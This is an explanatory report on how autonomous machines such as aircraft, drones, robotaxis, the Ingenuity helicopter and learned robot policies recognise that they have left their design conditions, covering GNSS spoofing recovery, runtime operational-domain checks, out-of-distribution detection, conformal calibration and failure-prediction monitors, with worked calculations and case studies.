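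Airliners can navigate by radio stations on the ground, which do not accumulate error as inertial sensors do. Some stations give an aircraft its distance from the station, others give its bearing, and an instrument landing system guides it to the runway. Air traffic controllers can also use radar to direct a crew. EASA recommends keeping these older systems in service and checking before departure that an aircraft's backups do not depend on GNSS. It also tells airlines to consider carrying fuel for longer approaches and more time in holding patterns.

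New radio systems may eventually help smaller machines. Zeng and colleagues discuss estimating a drone's position from 5G base stations, which works only where there is 5G coverage. *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* (Cockfield, 2026) describes Pulsar-0, a satellite in low orbit whose navigation signals are about 100 times as strong as those of GPS. Because received jamming power falls with the square of distance, this would cut a jammer's range in open space to about a tenth, for example from 30 kilometers to 3.

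### Why a receiver may stay wrong afterward

A receiver does not always regain a good position after it leaves the area of interference. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that, in a significant number of cases, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover. EASA warns that an aircraft may be unable to use GNSS for the rest of its flight.

GPS receivers store the time, their last position and the satellites' orbits so that they can find signals faster. False signals can corrupt all three. A GPS satellite moves at nearly 4 kilometers per second, so a receiver whose clock is an hour wrong will calculate a position for the satellite that is about 14,000 kilometers from its true place in orbit. The receiver may then search for satellites that are below the horizon, or reject real signals because they conflict with its stored data.

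The false data can also spread to other systems. The navigation filter may have used false positions to "correct" its inertial estimate, and other equipment may have copied the wrong time. OPSGROUP reports that the terrain warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS reception returns. It produces so many false alerts that crews may get used to ignoring them. OPSGROUP is also concerned that a receiver can look normal to the crew while containing false data.

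Recovery may therefore require clearing the receiver's stored data and restoring the navigation filter to an estimate saved before the interference began. Software also has to check the new satellite position before using it. Inertial sensors are little help by then, because after five minutes without correction the system in the earlier example would accept a position that was off by more than a kilometer. A radio beacon or a recognized landmark would be a much stronger check.

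## How can a machine recognise that it has left the conditions it was designed for?

Every method in the earlier sections works only under certain conditions. For instance, a camera can replace satellite navigation only in good light and over textured ground, and the X-31 team relied on dry desert air.

How a machine can recognize that such a condition no longer holds depends on whether its designers anticipated the condition and wrote a check for it. If they set a limit that a sensor can check, such as a maximum wind speed, the machine can compare the sensor's reading with that limit. Often, though, designers rely on an assumption without writing a check for it, as ispace's did when they assumed in their lander's software that the ground would not drop 3 kilometers at once. If a condition never occurred to the designers, the machine has no test for it and can only detect that its readings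 look unusual.

### Turning a written limit into a runtime check

Engineers first have to decide what to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows one way to do this for a car that parks itself. It starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and works back through the events that could lead to it. The car might detect the pedestrian too late or brake poorly. Detection depends on rain, fog and light, braking depends on the road surface, and speed affects both.

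Each condition then gets a unit and a set of ranges. In their scheme, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimeters per hour, and the thickest category of fog means visibility below 60 meters. They refine these limits with a decision tree, an algorithm that looks for cutoffs separating safe simulation runs from unsafe ones. An engineer needs to check the results, because the rules can contradict each other. In their printed example, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 kilometers per hour outside the ODD, while another, for the same light and visibility, puts speeds above 56.64 inside it unless the rain is too heavy.

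The alarm also has to go off before the machine reaches the limit, because sensors make errors and responses take time:

alarm level = limit − allowance for sensor error − (rate of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose the delivery drone can handle winds up to 12 meters per second, and its wind estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Allowing three standard deviations for error lowers the limit to 10.5. If the wind is rising by 0.5 meters per second every minute and the nearest landing site is three minutes away, the wind will rise by another 1.5 while the drone flies there. The drone should therefore head for the site when its estimate reaches 9 meters per second, even though on many days the wind would never have reached 12. If the landing site were one minute away, the drone could wait until its estimate reached 10.

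Some departures from a machine's design conditions are easier to predict than others. A map shows the edge of a robotaxi's service area many kilometers ahead, but a car may have only seconds of warning before it enters a bank of fog. Conditions can also combine, so a drone that can cope with a strong wind or a heavy parcel may not cope with both at once. A monitor that checks each limit separately will not detect this.

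### When the envelope shrinks

Written limits usually describe an undamaged machine. *Certifiable Autonomous Flight Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins (2011), describes an F-16 fighter with one aileron (a wing surface that controls roll) jammed at 10 degrees. The jet can fly steadily in a straight line only at low speed, so a pilot or autopilot could lose control while flying well within the limits for an undamaged jet.

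Designers cannot calculate an envelope in advance for every possible kind of damage, so Atkins describes a way for the aircraft to find its new one in flight. Starting from a fast turn, the F-16 moves in small steps through conditions that it can hold steadily, updating its estimate of the envelope as it goes. It ends in a slow, straight, gentle descent suitable for a landing approach. Software can then plan a route to a runway that keeps the aircraft within the estimated envelope. Exploring is risky because the aircraft may find a limit by crossing it. Slower recovery from small disturbances, described in the section on failed parts, might give a safer warning.

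A machine may also have little time to explore. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost thrust in both engines, and its pilot landed on the Hudson River. Atkins later ran the case through a flight planner, which took less than a second to find glide paths back to the airport. The aircraft could reach one runway only if it turned back within about 10 seconds of losing thrust, and two others only if it turned back within about 20. Atkins concludes that a planning aid could have returned the aircraft to LaGuardia. The crew would have had to accept the plan almost at once, and controllers would have had to clear the departing traffic.

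Atkins also proposes widening the idea of a flight envelope beyond physical limits to include limits on computing, perception and the environment. A drone's safe speed shows why. To avoid an obstacle, the drone must see it from at least this far away:

distance needed = speed × processing delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If the drone can see 20 meters ahead, takes 0.2 seconds to process an image and brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it can fly safely at about 12 meters per second. Even with the motors and airframe unchanged, the safe speed drops to about 9 meters per second if the processor overheats and the delay rises to one second, or to about 8 if haze instead cuts the view to 10 meters.

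### Ariane 5 and a number that was too large

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exceeded a computing limit on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the rocket's inertial navigation system. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed.

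Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. To keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, they left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values in range. That was true for Ariane 4, but the specification for the inertial system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the system with realistic data from it.

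The computer did detect the error. Its designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, so the software shut the computer down to let a backup take over. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

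The failed calculation served no purpose after liftoff. Engineers had kept it running for the first part of the flight because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. If the software had capped the value at 32,767 and carried on, the mistake would have been harmless. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available estimate. A monitor that checks whether a value is in range therefore also needs a sensible response when the value is out of range.

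### Ingenuity over bare sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was planned to make at most five flights on Mars, but it made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024. In that time, several of the conditions that its engineers at JPL had designed for stopped holding, and the engineers kept it flying by sending changes from Earth.

One limit was air density. The engineers had designed Ingenuity for densities down to 0.0145 kilograms per cubic meter, but seasonal changes were expected to lower the density to about 0.012 later in 2021. A rotor's lift is proportional to air density and to the square of its speed, so keeping the same lift required about 10 percent more speed, or roughly 2,790 revolutions per minute instead of the original 2,537. The team tested the rotors at 2,800 on the ground, then flew at 2,700.

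In 2022, the inclinometer on the Ingenuity helicopter failed. Ingenuity used this sensor before takeoff to find which way was down, so the team sent a software patch that replaced its readings with an estimate from the other motion sensors. The original navigation software also assumed flat ground, so slopes caused errors in its estimates of position and speed. A larger update later that year added elevation maps to account for the terrain, and it also let the helicopter choose a safer landing spot.

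The engineers had time to diagnose each of these problems between flights, but no time to diagnose one during the last flight, on January 18, 2024, because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between the planets.

Ingenuity measured its horizontal motion with a downward-facing camera that tracked pebbles and other features on the ground. By January 2024 it had reached an area of sand ripples with few such features. Its 71st flight ended there in an unplanned early landing, and the team ordered a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find out where it was. JPL's account of the investigation, *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), says that about 20 seconds after takeoff, the software probably could not find enough features to track. Ingenuity then probably came down on the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, and the sudden tilt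 overloaded the rotor blades, snapping all four.

The helicopter was physically capable of that flight, which took it only 12 meters up, but it reached the limit of what it could perceive. The designers knew that their navigation method needed textured ground, and software can easily count the features it is tracking. But a low count in midair gave Ingenuity few options, because it needed an accurate horizontal speed to land safely, and without the camera it had only motion sensors that drift. Checking the ground before takeoff would have been more useful on earlier flights, when the helicopter could still choose a route over rockier terrain, because by the last flight it was already sitting on the sand.

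### Learning the limits from data

Experts can usually write down a range for each condition separately, but specifying how the conditions interact is much harder. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead try to derive the whole ODD from records of past operation.

Their method treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point. Any new combination gets a score from each recorded point, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls toward 0 as they grow further apart. The method then combines the scores:

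total score = 1 − (1 − score from point 1) × (1 − score from point 2) × …

If two recorded flights give a new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined score is 0.8. Points with close neighbors have a wider influence than isolated ones. The method uses records set aside earlier to choose the minimum combined score that counts as inside the ODD, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar cases. If engineers know that certain conditions are unsafe, the method narrows the influence of nearby points until those conditions score below a fixed level.

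Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They already knew its true ODD, so they could check the result on a million new combinations for each of its two parts. These are the results with the threshold set to exclude 10 percent:

| | Vertical avoidance | Horizontal avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
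| Test combinations that were truly inside the ODD | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted combinations that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Combinations truly inside that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method almost never accepted a combination from outside the ODD, but it rejected about half of those inside it. The 10 percent figure applies only to situations like the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD. The method would therefore raise many false alarms if it were used as a runtime monitor across the whole ODD.

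When the team cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD, a convex boundary (one with no dents or holes) drawn around all the data wrongly accepted 55 percent of points from that region. The new method accepted 4 percent, and about half a percent once the team had marked the region's points as forbidden. The score falls gradually as conditions become less familiar, so a machine could slow down or alert an operator before the score reached the threshold.

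Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a basic objection to this approach, which is that the limits of the data are not the limits of the system. If a drone can safely fly in winds of 12 meters per second but its operator has never flown it above 8, the derived ODD will end near 8. If the operator has often flown with a little ice on the propellers and been lucky, the derived ODD will include ice. The test could not measure this problem because it compared the derived ODD with one that was already known, and it included no mislabeled records or change in conditions between development and use. Christensen and colleagues offer the derived ODD as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgment and other safety tests.

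A machine that compares its situation with past data has at least some chance of detecting a condition that nobody foresaw, if the condition affects something it measures. Images are harder to compare than wind speeds, and the next section discusses how neural networks handle unfamiliar images.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Any designer of driverless cars would foresee a closed freeway lane, but a car may still struggle to recognize one. A closure can appear overnight and may be marked only by a row of cones.

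In April and May 2026, Waymo robotaxis entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six entries in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Each time, the car drove past ramp closure signs that it did not recognize. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

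According to the filing, the cars in the Bay Area entered construction zones because they failed to recognize them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better detection would not help if a car had seen the cones but steered between them to avoid something else.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. The new software helped cars recognise construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in one, so it no longer had to be certain before responding. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and every affected vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update by June 29. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on July 30 that the cars would return to Bay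 Area freeways within days.

The entries continued in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that documents for a second recall list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy.

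The June update did not solve the problem, but the counts are not enough to tell whether it helped. Judging that would require knowing how many closures the cars met and handled correctly. The comparison is also complicated by the number of recalled vehicles, which had grown by about 600.

Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment are there. The order followed two incidents in particular. Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car appeared to try to get around a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entry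 to November 5, but KQED's timing fits November 9 better, and Rivers also gives November 9 for an entry by three cars.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rivers notes that the company had used a similar stopgap earlier in the year, after a recall over flooded roads (discussed in a later section). The restriction replaces a boundary the cars could not reliably detect, such as a line of cones at night, with one they can, because their maps show which roads are freeways. However, passengers also lose the freeway trips that would have met no closure.

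### What the law requires

Some rules already require an automated vehicle to detect that it is leaving its ODD. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a person stays ready to take over. The system must recognize every situation in which it has to hand back control. If it can predict the event, such as the end of a motorway, it must alert the driver early enough that the car can still stop by itself before the event if the driver does not respond.

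A car may need to warn its driver long before it leaves the conditions it was designed for. It normally waits at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over and, if the driver does not, brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At 130 kilometers per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, it would travel about 360 meters while waiting and 160 while braking. The system therefore has to foresee leaving those conditions more than half a kilometer ahead. If it could not predict an event, it must alert the driver as soon as it detects the event.

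EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles covers cases where there may be no driver to alert. The system must recognize the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), detect when one of the ODD's conditions no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. When it reaches a boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a low-risk state, usually a safe stop. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems more generally and sent it to its parent body, with a vote planned for June.

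These duties are only as useful as the ODD, which the manufacturer writes. If an ODD lists "freeways" and does not mention closed lanes, the car does not have to recognise a row of cones as the edge of its ODD. Rules California adopted in 2018 have a similar weakness. They require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the ODD it has disclosed, and to describe what a vehicle will do if it ends up there.

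Potter reports that the DMV's November order also requires Waymo to prove, before the department reopens the freeways, that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a date for a decision.

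## How well can learned perception tell that it is seeing something unfamiliar?

Even a small camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so engineers cannot set a safe range for each one as they can for wind speed. Most machines that interpret images use a *neural network*, which learns from labeled examples to turn those numbers into an answer such as "runway" or "pedestrian". An input unlike the network's training data is called *out-of-distribution*.

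The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two main ways that input can be unfamiliar to a network. In a *covariate shift*, familiar things look different, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a *semantic shift*, the content is new, such as a road sign that was not in the training data. The network still gives an answer in both cases.

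### Why a network can be confident about something new

A network that sorts images into categories first reduces each image to a list of numbers called *features*. It uses these to give every category a score, then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a category = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a network is trained to recognize three road signs and gives them scores of 4, 1 and 0, which convert to a probability of 94 percent for the first sign. A strange image might produce scores of −6, −9 and −10, all far lower than usual, but the first sign still gets 94 percent because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, and the network has no category for "none of these".

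A network's confidence can even rise as an image becomes stranger. Training teaches the network to separate the categories, but not to be less certain about images unlike any of them. If an unusual image doubles the feature values, it can double the category scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability to 99.7 percent. Adding a "none of these" category helps only partly, because engineers would need training examples of everything else the machine might meet.

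### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The detector that needs the least computation raises an alarm when the network's *output confidence*, its top probability, is low. It misses any strange image that produces a confident answer. A variant called the energy score uses the overall level of the scores, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. This level, measured by the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, is 4.1 for the ordinary sign and −5.9 for the strange image. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five such methods in which the plain top probability did best overall, though no method did best on every dataset.

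A second approach measures the *distance from the training features*. Engineers record the features of the training images, then calculate the average for each category and how the features vary together. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here *f* is the new image's list of features, μ is the average for the nearest category, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An image that is 2 above average on both has a distance of about 2, which is unremarkable. An image that is 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of about 9, because these features almost never move that far in opposite directions.

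*Disagreement among several models* is another sign of unfamiliarity. Engineers train, say, five networks from different random starting points. The networks should give similar answers on inputs close to the training data, but they may differ on other inputs because nothing in training forced them to agree there. Running five networks takes about five times the computing. Because they share training data, they can also all make the same mistake, like the identical altimeters described earlier.

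An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If it is trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Its *reconstruction error*, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels, can therefore be used to score how unfamiliar an image is. Hodge and colleagues report that this method is less accurate for images near the edge of the training data.

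None of these scores measures unfamiliarity directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence-based methods measure uncertainty instead, and feature-based methods measure distance between features. A confidence-based method may flag a pedestrian half hidden by a van, who is familiar but hard to classify, while a feature-based method may miss a new kind of vehicle because its features are almost the same as a truck's. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more training data and better uncertainty estimates do not remove these errors.

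The survey by Hodge and colleagues describes a similar gap. Detectors do much better on images that are very different from the training data than on images that look similar but show something else. Large models trained on both images and text have narrowed the gap. One detected similar-looking outliers with over 90 percent accuracy, but it had to be given the names of the outlier categories. Very few of the surveyed papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still report the longest it can take, which matters when a car has to brake in time.

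### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

A detector also needs a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets one from past scores without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use it to detect when a robot is about to fail at a task. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest unfamiliarity score from each of *M* successful runs and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, they set the threshold at this position in the list:

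position = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 runs and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 51. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent. With ten runs, the limit cannot be set below about 9 percent, and a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 runs.

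The guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs. It does not cover how many failures the detector will catch, because the calibration uses no failed runs.

The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose engineers calibrate a robot in daylight and get a threshold of 12, but every score rises by 3 at dusk. Any run that would have scored above 9 in daylight now raises an alarm. If 40 percent of successful runs score above 9 in daylight, the false-alarm rate rises from 10 percent to 40 percent at dusk. Recalibrating at dusk would restore the guarantee for those conditions, but engineers can recalibrate only for conditions they know about.

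### When unfamiliar frames are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar camera frames and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 frames it will raise an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones:

share of alarms that are correct = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94 percent

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is therefore correct. At 30 frames per second, a car with this detector would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts.

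Waiting for several alarms in a row, as in the damaged-propeller example, would help greatly if errors in different frames were independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be 1 in a million, and the detector would still flag all three frames of an unfamiliar scene 86 percent of the time. If 1 in 10,000 groups of three frames were unfamiliar, about 99 percent of alarms would be correct.

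But false alarms in consecutive frames are correlated. At 30 frames per second, a car traveling at 15 meters per second moves only half a meter between frames, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.8 percent. Waiting for three frames then removes only a fifth of the false alarms, and the share of all alarms that are correct stays at about 1 percent.

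Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much extra frames help in practice. Their monitor reads the internal activity of a lidar network and estimates whether the network has missed an object ahead of the car. They tested it on 6,019 frames, recorded half a second apart, of which 15 percent were "bad", meaning they contained a missed object. Using four frames instead of one raised the chance that the monitor ranked a randomly chosen bad frame above a randomly chosen good one from 68.6 to 70.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of bad frames, the false-alarm rate on good frames fell from 82 to 76 percent. At the lower rate, only about 18 percent of alarms would be correct, compared with 15 percent if frames were flagged at random.

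The lidar network's confidence scores were worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score. An object the network misses completely may also get no score.

Using more frames helps more when the detector looks for persistent problems and most of its false alarms come from isolated readings. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over a short window caused far fewer false alarms than using the score from a single moment, and delayed detection only slightly. Summing over the whole run was much slower, and it detected failed runs mainly because they lasted longer.

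### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A perfect novelty detector would still miss some of a network's mistakes, because a network may fail on a familiar input. It may also handle a new one well. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect inputs on which the network is wrong, whether or not they are new. They call these inputs *out-of-model-scope*.

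Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classifies 94 percent of the original test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 80, 55 and 38 percent as they brighten the images in three steps. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar.

Suppose a machine processes 1,000 original images and 1,000 from the first brightening step, and a perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened ones. The detector stops 196 errors but also throws away 804 correct answers. It accepts all the original images, including 63 that the machine gets wrong, so it misses about a quarter of all the errors.

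To test the argument more widely, Guérin and colleagues paired 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs, making 54 scenarios. The sets covered new categories, altered conditions such as blur, and deliberate attacks on the network. They simulated a perfect novelty detector using the known origin of each image. Even with new categories, where the network cannot be right, the detector missed more than 7 percent of errors in most cases because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks. They also compared six real monitors and found that those best at detecting novelty were not always best at detecting errors.

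A new input may also differ in a way that does not matter. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but it should not affect how the robot steers.

The reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an unfamiliar input is still a sign of conditions in which the system has not been tested. Hodge and colleagues agree that such an input is not necessarily unsafe, but they point out that a system's safety is not guaranteed outside the operating conditions for which there is evidence. Engineers only know that the network gets 80 percent of slightly brightened images right because someone tested it on labeled examples. In an untested condition, a machine has no such figure and no labels to check its answers against.

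Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. Engineers comparing monitors should count the network errors each one detects, as Guérin and colleagues propose. Unfamiliar conditions are still a reason for a machine to be more careful, even if its network turns out to be right.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, have since tested monitors for both novelty and error on the same task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026). They used a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing.

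The images came from a public dataset called LARD, whose synthetic views come from Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 were inside the ODD the team adopted. The team used 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, to train the network, and the remaining 1,458, showing five other runways, to tune it. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. The team also made 15 altered copies of the test set by applying each of five kinds of corruption at three strengths.

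They compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against written limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It did not check the weather because the dataset had no weather records.
- The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, color saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
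- The error monitor used features from just before the network's output. The team grouped the features from correct training detections and drew a box around each group, and the monitor rejected detections that fell outside every box.

A runway detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70 percent of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the ordinary test images. The team measured errors caught (*safety gain*), errors missed (*residual hazard*) and correct answers rejected (*availability cost*), each as a percentage of all images:

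| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD and novelty | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| ODD and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Novelty and error | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught nearly half the errors. But the monitors also rejected 40.8 percent of all images. Without them, 20.2 percent of images contained errors. The monitors caught 9.7 percentage points of that, and rejecting as many images at random would have caught 8.2. Of the images that all three accepted, 17.7 percent still contained errors, only slightly less than with no monitor. The error monitor was the most selective, with errors in about 38 percent of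 the images it rejected, compared with about 22 percent for each of the others. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, whose job is to reject images from outside the agreed limits even when the network gets them right.

The corrupted images gave a different result. These are the figures for the mildest and strongest versions, again as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors missed by novelty monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Errors missed by error monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
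|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur, mild | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6 | 0 | 38.4 | 48.6 | 15.4 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
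| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

When corruption was strongest, the novelty monitor caught nearly all the errors for every corruption type except frosted blur, mostly by rejecting almost every image. In strong fog, the network was still right on about 71 percent of images, and the novelty monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The error monitor rejected far fewer correct answers but missed most of the errors. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images, but the error monitor rejected only 13 percent.

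These results support monitoring for unfamiliar images. The error monitor relies on the network's own features, so a corruption that causes errors in the network can also cause errors in the monitor. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first, then using the error monitor on the rest. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach and judged each image separately, so more advanced monitors or a sequence of images from one landing might give better results.

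### Failure detection in learned robots

A robot *policy* is the learned rule that turns camera images and other inputs into movements. Its mistakes can build up, since each bad movement may put the robot in a less familiar position. FIPER, a detector developed by Römer and colleagues, scores two signs of trouble. The first is a run of unfamiliar images. The second is how widely the movements vary when the policy generates many possible next moves. A clear split between going left and going right around an obstacle is normal, but movements scattered in all directions suggest that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high.

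FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It caught 91 percent of failures, on average 30 percent of the way through the time allowed, but also raised false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. At those rates, if a robot failed in one run out of ten, only about 22 percent of alarms would be correct. These results use a threshold that varies over time and lacks the conformal guarantee. With a threshold method that has the guarantee for familiar conditions, FIPER raised false alarms in only 16 percent of successful runs but caught only 72 percent of failures.

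How well a detector works depends heavily on the robot and the task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on a real robot. Each score is the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50 percent. FIPER scored 80 percent at picking up cubes, 76 percent at stacking plates and 51 percent at folding cloth. The paper's own detector, which learns from both failed and successful runs and predicts the result of a movement before the robot makes it, scored 80, 90 and 71 percent on the same tasks. Early warnings were often unreliable. In one simulation, another detector raised its first alarm 16 percent of the way through failed runs on average, but its accuracy was only 53 percent.

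Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that a change in conditions can also make a calibrated detector less reliable. They added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to an existing detector's training and calibration data, then tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The added runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

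Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 with the first policy and 0.77 with the second, because more than half the runs failed. The improved detector beat those scores with only one of the two policies. The detector's scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of which an operator would probably never choose, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. But choosing one for new conditions requires data from those conditions.

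Monitors for driving models have similar trouble with false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. One group flagged five or six of nine unsafe plans but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. Some unsafe plans matched the reasoning perfectly, so a monitor that checks for mismatches could not detect them.

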